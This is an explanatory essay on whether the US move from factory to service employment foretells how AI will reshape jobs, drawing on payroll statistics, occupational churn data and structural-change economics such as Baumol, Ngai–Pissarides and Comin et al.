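# Does the US shift from manufacturing to services offer a precedent for how AI will change the mix of jobs?

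## The question and the terms it uses

Manufacturing employed more than a quarter of American payroll workers after the Second World War and employs under a tenth today. Total employment kept growing because hospitals, schools, restaurants, offices and other service employers added more jobs than factories lost. Unemployment rose in recessions, sometimes sharply, but the country did not have lasting mass unemployment. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a good deal of the office work that expanded in those years, so economists and officials are asking whether office work could shrink as factory work did, while other kinds of work again grow to replace it.

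Some people find this history reassuring because the economy as a whole found work for people, while others see a warning in what happened inside the declining industries. The economist James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* cites broadwoven textiles, which employed over 300,000 American production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, as good reason for concern about technology and jobs. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* treats the factory losses as the closest historical precedent for AI's effect on office workers, and adds that the hardest-hit communities never fully recovered. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, warns that cities may now underestimate AI, as manufacturing towns once underestimated the technology that threatened them.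 Part of the disagreement comes from the word "jobs", which covers several things that can move in different directions.

### Tasks, occupations and sectors

In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (2013), the MIT economist David Autor defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for doing tasks. An occupation is a job made up of many tasks. A sector is a group of industries, such as manufacturing or services.

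A hospital billing clerk's job shows how tasks, occupations and sectors are related. O*NET OnLine's *Billing and Posting Clerks*, part of the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists 28 tasks for the job. They include reviewing hospital records to compute charges, consulting insurance company representatives, preparing itemized bills, resolving discrepancies, answering questions and weighing envelopes to work out the postage. This clerk works in the health care sector. Someone who looks up shipping rates and prepares invoices for a trucking company has the same occupation in a different sector.

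Software has changed the work of billing clerks without eliminating the occupation. *Billing and Posting Clerks and Machine Operators*, a profile the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in the 2000s, describes how billing programs let clerks calculate charges and prepare the bill in a single step, while electronic delivery did away with printing and mailing. Clerks still had to check the entries, call insurers about reimbursement, and sort out disputed bills. The Bureau counted 542,000 of these workers in 2006 and expected 566,000 by 2016. O*NET OnLine lists 429,800 for 2024, about a fifth fewer than in 2006.

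The number of jobs in an occupation also depends on the sector that employs it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Clerks*, growing health care industries will need more billing clerks over the decade to 2033, while automated invoice software will let each clerk handle more bills. The Bureau expects these effects to nearly cancel out, leaving a gain of 2,300 jobs on a base of 449,000. Many hospitals and doctors' offices have also outsourced their billing to other companies. A clerk who moves to one of those companies may do the same tasks, but government statistics will count the job in business services instead of health care.

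Job recomposition means a change in the mix of tasks people do and of the occupations and industries they work in, whether or not total employment changes. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will mainly cause this kind of change, taking over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

Employment and wages in an occupation can move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two clerical occupations that, 40 years ago, computers seemed likely to eliminate. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the software took over. Accounting programs took over filing and basic arithmetic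 and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing calculations and left counting and stocking, which many more people could do. These cases are unusually stark, but Autor and Thompson report the same general pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The number of tasks software takes over is therefore a poor guide on its own to what happens to the people in a job.

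### Automation and offshoring

In Autor's framework, an employer assigns a task to domestic workers, foreign workers or capital, which includes machines and software, depending on which can do it at the lowest cost. Automation moves the task to capital, and offshoring moves it to workers in another country. Imports have much the same effect as offshoring when a foreign company makes the whole product.

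Automation and offshoring can look identical to an American worker who has lost a task to one of them, and they tend to affect the same kinds of work. Routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down, are the easiest to automate, and Autor notes that they may also be well suited to offshoring. The choice between automating and offshoring then depends on cost. Nissan's robots were presumably just as capable in India as in Japan, but Autor reports that the company used them extensively in its Japanese car plants and far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high.

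This difference matters for the comparison with AI because employers who offshore work still pay a person somewhere to do it, while employers who automate it may not need anyone with that ability. Studies of import competition can therefore show how workers and towns cope when local demand for their work collapses, but not what happens when a kind of human labor is no longer scarce anywhere.

Offshoring can help workers at home as well as hurt them. *Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2008) shows in a theoretical model that cheaper offshoring has a productivity effect, which benefits the type of domestic worker whose tasks are easiest to move abroad. Under some conditions, every group at home can gain.

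### General-purpose AI, exposure and the labor share

General-purpose AI is AI that can take on a wide range of mental tasks, including new ones, without developers having to build it for each. A billing program, by contrast, carries out steps that its programmers specified. Autor and Thompson trace the difference to how the systems acquire their abilities. Earlier machines needed explicit instructions, so they couldn't do the many things that people do without being able to explain how, such as making a compelling argument or recognizing a friend's face in a baby photograph. Modern AI systems can learn such abilities from examples. In a hospital billing office, AI could now plausibly read an insurer's refusal letter and draft the reply, which no one could have reduced to a list of rules.

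AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not a measure of jobs lost. The best-known estimate comes from a team at OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Teddy Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), the team found that the AI model GPT-4, together with likely future software, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. Tawil describes such estimates as an upper bound on the disruption current models could cause. But the bound applies only to the abilities the researchers had in mind, and it rises as models improve. Even a very high exposure score for billing clerks would not show whether hospitals will employ fewer of them, pay them less, or have them spend more time on disputed claims.

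The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Autor and Thompson put it at roughly 60 percent of value added in today's industrialized economies. It can fall even when everyone who wants a job has one.

### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting AI to repeat the earlier shift rests on four premises:

1. Machines and imports took over many of the tasks that American factory workers used to do.
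2. Goods became cheaper as a result, and this freed income for people to spend on other things.
3. Work moved to activities where human ability was still scarce.
4. The scarce ability was mainly thinking, in a broad sense that includes judgment and communication.

The argument is that if AI raises productivity in office work as machines did in factory work, services will become cheaper, people will spend the savings on other things, and workers will move to the industries that produce those things.

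Richard Baldwin's *The Nature of technology, structural transformation, and the nature of work* gives one of the fullest accounts of why the shift from manufacturing to services went as it did. Baldwin argues that from about 1970, computers provided better replacements for manual workers and better tools for people who worked with their heads. The replacements pushed workers out of factories even as industrial output kept rising, and the tools drew them into services. Most service jobs, from teaching nuclear physics to arranging flowers, were protected by what Baldwin calls "humans' cogitative monopoly", because computers could not think.

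Baldwin also sees that AI threatens the monopoly. Machine learning provides substitutes for head work, and by Baldwin's count 80 to 90 percent of the workforce is in services. John Sfakianakis (2025), in *AI, work and the future of employment*, notes that tractors freed farmhands to move into factories, but asks "where will lawyers go when contracts write themselves"? This challenges the claim that work moves to wherever human ability is still scarce. If thinking was what made people hard to replace, and AI supplies it cheaply, there may be no scarce human ability left for work to move to.

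It could still point to something other than thinking. When Baldwin adds AI to a simple model of the economy, workers move back from offices into manual work. This result depends on algorithms improving faster than industrial robots, and all workers' real wages fall in the first phase. Some empirical evidence supports the direction of the shift. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* describes research by Bryan Seegmiller and colleagues, who analyzed nearly 200 years of data on innovations and occupations. They found that as workplaces use more AI, relative demand for white-collar jobs declines and blue-collar jobs make up a larger share of employment. A larger share doesn't establish whether blue-collar work would grow enough to employ the people leaving offices.

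Autor and Thompson also consider a more extreme case, in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people. Beachfront property and social status would still be scarce, but human labor would not be, and most people would have nothing to sell.

### The range of current views

Tawil, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts prominent opinion into three loose camps. The "alarmed", among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to take over much office work within about ten years. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. The "excited" believe AI will create more opportunities for human labor than it eliminates, though some of them, including Autor, think this is possible but far from certain.

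The camps disagree about how quickly AI will improve and spread through workplaces, and about how much new work it will create. The excited rely most on the precedent, since they expect people to spend the savings from AI on services and physical work that are hard to automate. The alarmed reply that businesses may put much of the money into further automation. The patient point instead to electricity, which factories took more than forty years to reorganize around. A similar delay with AI would give workers time to adjust even if the excited are wrong about new jobs.

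### Three separate promises

Much of this debate is about the number of jobs, but the shift to services could be a precedent for three different outcomes: total employment holds up, displaced workers recover, and wages and labor's share of income don't fall.

Total employment is the easiest of these to check, although the unemployment rate can miss some of the change. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. Layoff counts also leave out graduates who are never hired.

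Showing whether displaced workers recovered requires evidence that follows the same people, or at least the same places, over time. If a machinist is laid off and a nurse is hired, total employment is unchanged, even if the machinist never works again. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of new expertise for people to learn, but they point out that the workers who gain from new expertise are typically not the ones who lost out. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became computer programmers.

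Wages and the labor share can fall even when both of the other promises are kept in some form, as happens in Baldwin's model of the earlier shift. The model assumes that every worker stays employed, so it is not evidence that AI would leave everyone in work. As robots improve, the real wage of workers whose strength is manual skill falls by about 29 percent. It stays there while they move into services, and recovers fully only after all of them have left manufacturing and the robots' capacity has doubled again. Labor's share of income drops from 100 percent to 50 percent and does not recover, because households in the model always spend half their money on manufactured goods, which only robots now produce. The exact figures follow from Baldwin's simplifying assumptions, but the record since 1970 is similar in some ways. Baldwin notes that labor's share of GDP fell and inequality rose as workers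 moved from factories to services.

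## Employment records: where American jobs went as factory work declined

The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers every month how many people are on their payrolls, and its count of factory jobs goes back to 1939. These records are good evidence on whether total employment held up as factory work declined, but much weaker evidence on whether displaced workers recovered, because the survey counts jobs and doesn't follow the people who hold them.

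### The share fell before the number of jobs did

For about a decade after the Second World War, roughly three in ten payroll jobs were in manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the postwar high at 32 percent, in May 1953. By June 1979 the share had fallen to 22 percent, even though the number of factory jobs reached its all-time peak of just under 19.6 million that month, because employment elsewhere had grown faster.

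Manufacturing's share of US payroll jobs fell from about 32 percent in 1953 to just under 22 percent in 1979, even though the number of factory jobs grew. Factories employed 16.3 million people in May 1953 and 19.6 million in June 1979, an increase of a fifth. Over the same period, total payroll employment rose by more than three quarters, from roughly 50 million to 90 million. Some of that growth came from people leaving farm work, because the payroll survey leaves out agricultural workers and counted them only once they took other jobs.

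The number of factory jobs also fell after 1979, slowly at first. It averaged 17.3 million in 2000 and 11.5 million in 2010, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Total U.S. manufacturing employment, 1970–2013*. The country lost about 2.3 million factory jobs in the two decades after the peak and 5.7 million in the next ten years, a third of the remainder. Most of the steep drops came with recessions, and imports and machines both contributed.

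Factory employment has recovered a little since then, but it has grown more slowly than employment in the rest of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 12.3 million factory jobs in November 2015, 8.6 percent of the total. Its report *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the number at 12.68 million in October 2026, 8.0 percent of 159.29 million payroll jobs. The bureau reported a further gain of 13,000 that November, for a total of about 12.7 million, more than 350,000 above the 2015 level.

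People who cite the factory precedent can therefore have very different histories in mind. From 1953 to 1979, the country moved toward services by adding jobs outside manufacturing, and manufacturing employment as a whole did not have to shrink. Between 2000 and 2010, manufacturing employment fell by a third. If AI follows the earlier pattern, office employment could keep growing for years while its share of all jobs declines, and most of the adjustment would come from new workers starting out in other fields. The later pattern would force millions of people to change jobs mid-career. The overall shift includes both patterns, so the change in shares between 1953 and 2026 cannot show which one to expect.

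### Which services grew, and what they pay

The table compares employment in June 1979, when factory jobs peaked, with October 2026. The pay figures are private-sector averages for October 2026.

| Sector | Jobs, June 1979 (millions) | Jobs, October 2026 (millions) | Average hourly pay | Average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 19.6 | 12.7 | $37.24 | $1,508 |
| Private education and health services | 6.8 | 28.1 | $36.67 | $1,203 |
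| Professional and business services | 7.3 | 22.6 | $46.25 | $1,702 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 6.6 | 17.0 | $23.90 | $609 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18.3 | 28.8 | $32.19 | $1,101 |
| Financial activities | 4.8 | 9.1 | $49.74 | $1,865 |
| Government | 16.0 | 23.3 | not published in this series | not published in this series |
| All payroll jobs | 90.1 | 159.3 | $38.00 (private only) | $1,307 (private only) |

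Private education and health services added 21.3 million jobs, about three times as many as manufacturing lost. Professional and business services added 15.3 million, and leisure and hospitality added 10.3 million. These three sectors account for about two thirds of the net growth in payroll employment since 1979. *The 1980's* (Plunkert 1990), a review of the decade for the Bureau's journal, found that one new job in four was already in business or health services.

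Government added 7.3 million jobs, but its share of employment fell because total employment grew faster, much as happened to manufacturing before 1979. The "government" label is a little misleading, since about 10.8 million of today's 23.3 million government workers work in public education. Public school teachers are counted under government, while private school teachers are counted under education and health.

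Retail is the largest part of trade, transportation and utilities, with 15.5 million jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted slightly more, 15.6 million, in November 2015, so retail employment has been flat for about a decade. Office workers displaced today would not have the expanding retail sector that laid-off factory workers could turn to in the 1980s.

Weekly pay depends heavily on which service job replaces a factory job. Education and health pay almost as much per hour as manufacturing, but the average week is 32.8 hours instead of 40.5, so weekly pay is a fifth lower. Retail workers average $26.55 an hour and $802 a week. Leisure and hospitality workers earn about 40 percent of the weekly factory figure, because their hourly pay is low and their average week is only 25.5 hours. Replacing a million factory jobs with a million restaurant jobs would leave total employment unchanged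 but greatly reduce total pay.

These averages include managers' pay, which may distort the comparison for someone leaving an assembly line. Production workers in manufacturing average $30.43 an hour. Nonsupervisory workers average more in education and health ($33.74) and in professional and business services ($39.07), but much less in retail ($22.45) and leisure and hospitality ($21.40). A machinist who retrained as a nurse might well have earned more per hour, but one who went to work in a store probably earned less.

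Jobs also vary widely within each sector. Health care includes surgeons and the 1.9 million employees of home health care agencies. Professional and business services includes 1.25 million jobs in legal services, but also 8.6 million in administrative and support services, which covers temporary workers, security guards and office cleaners. Restaurants and bars, with their cooks and dishwashers, employ 12.4 million people, nearly as many as all of manufacturing. The category "services" is therefore not much help in predicting what kind of job a displaced worker will get.

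### Occupational change since 1880

Payroll records classify people by employer, so an accountant at a car company counts as a manufacturing worker. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, look at what people do instead. They combined census records from 1880 to 2000 with later government surveys, and sorted workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad occupational groups that stay roughly consistent over time. For each group they calculated its share of all jobs at the start and end of a decade. They then took the size of each change, ignoring whether it was up or down, and added the changes together:

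churn = |change in group 1's share| + |change in group 2's share| + … + |change in group 20's share|

For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to the churn index. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4. The index counts each shift twice because any gain in one group's share is matched by losses in others. A churn of 10 percentage points therefore means that a net 5 percent of employment has moved from shrinking groups to growing ones.

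By this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most disruptive period in the history of the US labor market. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transportation's fell from 15 percent to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads. Professional and clerical work grew quickly. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest in the series. Deming and colleagues say this is mainly because the earlier changes were so large. The move out of farming was almost complete by 1970, and the later decline of blue-collar and office work was steady but smaller. During this calm period, Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne published a widely cited estimate that computers could soon take over nearly half of US jobs.

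The calm period, from 1990 to 2017, includes the decade in which factories lost 5.7 million jobs. That was a third of manufacturing employment but only about 4 percent of all payroll jobs, too small a share to noticeably raise a national index of churn across 20 occupational groups. Churn is also a net measure. If one person leaves production work and another enters it, the index does not change, whatever happened to the person who left. Low churn is therefore compatible with severe losses in particular towns and industries, and it does not show that the factory decline was easy to absorb.

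The picture changes after 2017. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was among the lowest on record, but when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. A second survey running to 2024 gave a slightly higher figure still. Some of the increase may simply reflect the longer windows, since shares have more time to drift over 12 or 14 years than over nine. But several of the changes are large:

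- Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, while high-paid occupations gained slightly more than 4. In the decade before 2010, low-paid and high-paid work had both grown at the expense of the middle.
- Growth in low-paid service jobs such as cooks, cleaners and home health aides stalled after 2010. By 2024, service employment outside health support was back to about where it had been twenty years earlier.
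- Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, mostly because of software.
- Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment. Over the same decade employers added about a million jobs for people who stock shelves and fill orders, an increase of nearly 60 percent.

Chatbots cannot explain much of this, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and the pandemic disrupted many of the same occupations. Deming and colleagues suspect that older kinds of AI, which online retailers use to recommend products and manage stock, contributed to the fall in retail sales jobs. They leave open whether the faster pace will last.

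Office work had also been changing for decades before generative AI. The share of jobs held by secretaries, typists and similar workers fell from 5.8 percent in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024. The country added four million managers between 2013 and 2023, although some of them may be former office supervisors with a new title. So far, the decline of routine office work has coincided with growth in better-paid office work, which is encouraging if AI mainly takes over clerical tasks but less so if it can also do much of what managers and analysts do.

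### The exit from farming

Some people find reassurance in the earlier decline of farm work. In 1880 more than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm laborers. According to Deming and colleagues, the share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade and reached 3 percent by 1970, while farm output kept rising. Blue-collar work, which includes construction, transportation and repair as well as factory production, later declined at almost the same pace, from about 40 percent of jobs in 1960 to 20 percent in 2010.

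Farming mechanized slowly. Inventors had steam-powered threshing machines in the early 1800s, but farmers began using steam traction engines to thresh grain only in the 1860s, and tractors completed the mechanization of farming in the 1910s and 1920s. A decline that takes ninety years can happen largely through farm children choosing other work. It was still disruptive because most of the other jobs were in cities and people had to move to take them. The churn index does not capture this disruption.

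The blue-collar share of employment was about 40 percent in both 1880 and 1960. Many farmhands took factory jobs, but factory work grew partly by replacing other manual work, such as jobs on the railroads. Most of the growth that offset farming's decline was therefore outside blue-collar work. Professional jobs alone, including managers, teachers, engineers and doctors, rose from less than 10 percent of employment in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024.

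This weakens the decline of farm work as a second, independent precedent for AI. When people left farms, and later when they left factories, much of the job growth was in work that depends on thinking and communicating. Neither episode shows where workers would go if that kind of work declined.

### What the totals hide

Factories kept producing when they stopped hiring. Plunkert notes that after the recessions of the early 1980s, some manufacturing industries regained their earlier output with fewer workers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Myth of America's Declining Manufacturing Sector* calculated that manufacturing made up 25 percent of inflation-adjusted national output in 1950 and 24 percent in 1981. The Heritage Foundation is an advocacy group and was arguing against industrial policy, but its figures are consistent with those in Deming and colleagues, which show that output per hour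 grew faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy from 1970 to the early 2000s.

Economists disagree about how much manufacturing output grew after about 1990 because of the way computers are counted. Government statisticians adjust for quality, so a computer that is twice as powerful as last year's and sells for the same price counts as more output. Computers improved so quickly that they can raise total manufacturing output even if furniture plants and steel mills are making little more than before. Some economists see this as real growth, since buyers did get more computing for their money. Others think it hides weak production in most other factories. The disagreement matters for the AI comparison because it affects how we explain the lost jobs. If output grew strongly while employment fell, machines are a good explanation, but if most factories were barely producing more,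 lost sales to foreign competitors become a more plausible one.

Contracting out makes the decline of factory jobs look larger than it was. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assigns each workplace to an industry by its main activity, so a car plant's cleaners count as service workers once the plant contracts out the cleaning. Temporary workers on an assembly line are likewise counted under the agency that pays them. Temporary help, security and building services employed 5.9 million people in October 2026. Many of them work in offices, shops and hospitals, so contracting out probably accounts for only part of the 6.9 million factory jobs lost since 1979.

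Only 8.8 million of the 12.7 million people in manufacturing are production workers. The rest include managers, engineers and clerks, whose work is more like that of an insurance company's staff than that of a welder. AI could therefore reduce manufacturing employment without replacing anyone on the factory floor.

Changes in the industry codes also make it harder to compare individual industries over time. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data, fabricated metals and machinery had 3.53 million jobs in January 1990 under the old codes but 3.04 million under the new ones. The change in codes alone lowered the industry's count by 487,000 jobs, more than the 421,000 it actually lost over the next 29 years. The figures for manufacturing as a whole have no such break.

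Much of the growth in service employment came from people who had never worked in a factory. Women's participation in paid work rose sharply in the mid-twentieth century. In October 2026 women held 50.1 percent of all payroll jobs, with 76.6 percent of those in private education and health services but 28.7 percent of those in manufacturing. Some of the new jobs also involve work that families used to do at home without pay, such as child care, which employs 1.1 million people. Total employment could therefore grow quickly even if few former factory workers moved into the expanding sectors.

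Women's entry into paid work also hid a decline among men. Deming and colleagues note that a commission President Lyndon Johnson set up in 1964 recommended a guaranteed minimum income to help workers through an expected wave of automation. The wave did not arrive, and a substantially larger share of the population is employed now than then. But a smaller share of men are in the labor force, and the automation of blue-collar production work hit men with less education hardest.

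The unemployment rate leaves out most of these men because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work or waiting to be recalled from a layoff. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 43.5 million men aged 16 and over were outside the labor force in October 2026, when the unemployment rate was 4.1 percent. Many were retired or studying, and only 2.7 million said they wanted a job. The figures do not show how many of the rest had once wanted a job and given up.

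## Economic theory: why spending and workers moved to services

Payroll records show that service jobs multiplied while factory jobs declined. Economists have two main explanations. The first is that factories needed fewer and fewer workers for each product, while a teacher or a nurse could not serve many more people than before. The second is that people spend a larger share of their money on services as they become richer.

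Slow productivity growth in services and rising incomes probably both contributed to the shift, but they lead to different expectations about AI. If workers moved to services because productivity grew slowly there, AI that speeds up services could push them out again. If rising incomes were the main cause, consumers might keep buying more services however quickly productivity grows, but that would help workers only if people, rather than AI, still provide those services.

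### The Baumol effect

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and activities where it rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role labor plays in the product. Someone buying an air conditioner has no reason to care how many hours of work it took to make, so the manufacturer can keep reducing them. In teaching, the labor is much of what people pay for, and many parents judge a school by its class sizes. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour to perform, and the audience would object to any attempt to reduce that labor.

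Schools and orchestras compete with factories for workers, so wages in all three tend to rise together. If factory productivity and wages both rise by 2 percent a year, the labor cost of each factory product stays the same. If schools also raise pay by 2 percent a year but teach no more pupils per teacher, the labor cost of each lesson rises by 2 percent a year. Services therefore become more expensive relative to goods, even if they are well run.

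Whether workers then move into services depends on how consumers respond to the higher price. For example, an economy might have 100 workers, each of whom can at first produce one unit of goods or one unit of services. Its consumers want one unit of services with each unit of goods, whatever the prices.

| Change in productivity | Goods workers | Service workers | Units of each consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
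| None: each worker produces one unit | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Goods workers produce four times as much | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Service workers produce four times as much | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Both produce four times as much | 50 | 50 | 200 |

If only goods workers become four times as productive, 20 of them can make 80 units, which leaves 80 people to provide 80 units of service. Thirty workers have moved from goods to services, and everyone consumes 60 percent more. If both sectors become four times as productive, the workers are again split evenly between them. In this example, workers move because of the gap in productivity between the sectors, and they always move toward the less productive one.

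The third row of the table complicates the precedent. If productivity improves in services but not in goods production, the same logic that explains why workers left factories implies that 30 workers would move back.

Baumol also expected the shift to slow economic growth. In the example, if goods workers become four times as productive again, only about 6 of them are needed, and consumption rises from 80 units to 94. That is a gain of 18 percent, compared with 60 percent the first time, because nearly everyone already works in services, where productivity isn't rising.

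Customers don't always keep buying a service as its price rises. Baumol's examples of activities that shrank or nearly disappeared include handmade pottery, theater, and large houses that need a staff. If the consumers in the example always spent half their money on goods and half on services, no workers would change sectors when goods output per worker quadrupled. Fifty workers would make 200 units of goods, and the other 50 would still provide 50 units of service.

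### The condition on substitution

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily people switch between two things when one becomes relatively cheaper. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when services become 10 percent more expensive relative to goods, people buy about 5 percent fewer services relative to goods. They still spend relatively more on services, because the price rises by more than the quantity falls. In the 100-worker example, the elasticity is zero.

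Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, worked out what this means for employment in an economy with any number of sectors. For a service and a good that both go only to consumers, their result is:

growth in (service jobs ÷ goods jobs) = (1 − σ) × (productivity growth in goods − productivity growth in services)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, workers move toward the sector with slower productivity growth, as Baumol described. If σ is exactly 1, each sector keeps its share of workers and the faster-improving one produces more. If σ is above 1, workers move toward the faster-improving sector because its falling prices attract so many new purchases. When productivity grows equally fast in both sectors, each sector's share of workers stays the same whatever the value of σ. Factories also make equipment for other businesses,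 and in this model employment in making that equipment doesn't shrink as long as investment remains a steady share of output.

The formula gives a rough idea of how large the Baumol effect could have been. Liu's *Generative AI* (2024), a World Bank paper, reports that output per worker in high-income countries grew by more than 4 percent a year in manufacturing and about 1.5 percent in services between 1950 and 2010. With a gap of 2.5 percentage points and an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of service jobs to goods jobs would grow by 1.25 percent a year and double in about 55 years. In the United States, the ratio of other payroll jobs to manufacturing jobs grew by about 2.3 percent a year between 1953 and 2026. The comparison is only approximate because it applies an average for rich countries to one country and treats everything outside manufacturing as services. Still, it suggests that the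 Baumol effect is large enough to matter but probably too small to explain the whole shift.

Cheaper goods can't be the only cause of the shift, so something else must also be increasing demand for services. When the elasticity is below 1, differences in productivity growth alone would make people spend more on services relative to goods, but buy slightly fewer services relative to goods. Ngai and Pissarides cite older research in which the quantities changed much less than the spending did, which fits a low elasticity. But in data from dozens of countries, spending on services and the quantity of services, both measured relative to manufactured goods, usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.87.

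### The income effect

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, argue that income is the missing cause. Economists had long known that richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. In many earlier models built to capture this pattern, households first buy a fixed minimum of necessities and then divide the rest of their money in constant proportions. The income effect in such models fades quickly, because the minimum soon becomes a trivial share of spending. Comin and colleagues estimate that in the United States this share would never exceed 0.1 percent.

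Their own model lets the income effect persist however rich people become. For services and manufactured goods, it can be written as:

log (services spending ÷ goods spending) = (1 − σ) × log (services price ÷ goods price) + (1 − σ) × (a − b) × log (real consumption) + a constant

The first term is the price effect, the same force as in Ngai and Pissarides, and the second is the income effect. Here a and b measure how strongly demand for services and goods, respectively, responds to income. If a is larger than b, richer people spend relatively more on services even when prices don't change.

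Comin and colleagues estimated these numbers from surveys of household spending in the United States from 1999 to 2010 and in India from 2007 to 2012. They also used data on employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, covering an average of 42 years per country since the Second World War.

For the average American household, a 10 percent increase in total spending raised spending on services by about 12 percent, on manufactured goods by about 8 percent, and on food at home by about 4 percent. The pattern was similar for households above and below the median income, and in India, where food took up 52 percent of the average household's budget, compared with 12 percent in the American survey. This consistency gives some reason to expect the income effect to continue as people get richer, though nobody has data on households as rich as the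 more optimistic AI forecasts imply.

The estimated elasticity of substitution ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 across versions. Because it was always below 1, the Baumol effect works in the expected direction in this model too, but it is smaller than the income effect. A 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues concluded that income effects account for over 75 percent of structural change. In 2020 they revised this to over 73 percent and described it more narrowly as a share of the within-country employment shifts that their model predicts.

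The figure comes from calculating how much employment would have varied if only prices, or only incomes, had changed. For services relative to manufacturing, prices alone account for 27 percent of the predicted variation, leaving 73 percent that they do not explain. Incomes alone account for 84 percent. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because prices and incomes did not move independently. For farming relative to manufacturing, incomes alone account for 98 percent.

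The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, because the model accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in employment shares that remains after subtracting each country's average, though this is about twice as much as either of the two leading alternatives. In the richer countries of the OECD, price effects alone account for 36 percent of the predicted shift from manufacturing to services. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model, earlier concluded that prices and incomes mattered about equally.

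Part of that disagreement comes from Comin and colleagues' assumption that people's sensitivity to prices stays constant as the economy grows. When they fitted a model like Boppart's to artificial data generated by their own model, prices appeared to explain four times as much as they should have. This test shows how much the choice of model matters, but not which model describes real consumers correctly. There is strong evidence that income effects were important, but the claim that they explain three quarters of the shift depends on details that economists still dispute.

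For AI, the income effect improves the outlook in the last row of the 100-worker table. When both sectors become four times as productive, people are four times as rich and may no longer want goods and services in equal amounts. If they want three units of service with each unit of goods, 25 workers make goods and 75 provide services, even though productivity has grown equally in both sectors. This is why the economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, uses income effects to forecast where people will work once AI has automated much of production.

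Higher spending on services does not necessarily create many jobs, however. The services in the American survey include housing and utilities as well as health care and restaurant meals. A family that gets richer and moves to a more expensive apartment spends more on services without creating much work. Even a strong income effect shows only what people want to buy, and the number of jobs that result depends on how much labor is needed to provide it.

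### Why automation first added jobs in textiles, steel and cars

Broad sectors such as manufacturing can hide large differences between industries. Bessen studied American textiles, steel and cars and found that employment in all three grew for decades while machines rapidly reduced the labor needed for each unit, then fell. Steel employed over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, and says imports also contributed, especially after the mid-1990s.

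Cotton textiles show how automation can add jobs. In the nineteenth century, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making it took about three times as much labor even with the new machines. Bessen recounts in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early 1800s had one set of clothing, and cloth was expensive and slow to make. When power looms made cloth cheaper, people bought more clothes. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts could not increase sales nearly as much.

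Bessen explains this with a simple model. Output equals productivity times the number of workers, and competition keeps prices in line with labor costs. A 1 percent rise in productivity then lowers the price by about 1 percent and changes employment by:

percentage change in jobs = ε − 1

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. If ε is 2, sales quadruple and the industry needs twice as many workers. If ε is 0.5, sales rise by only about 41 percent and the industry loses 29 percent of its jobs.

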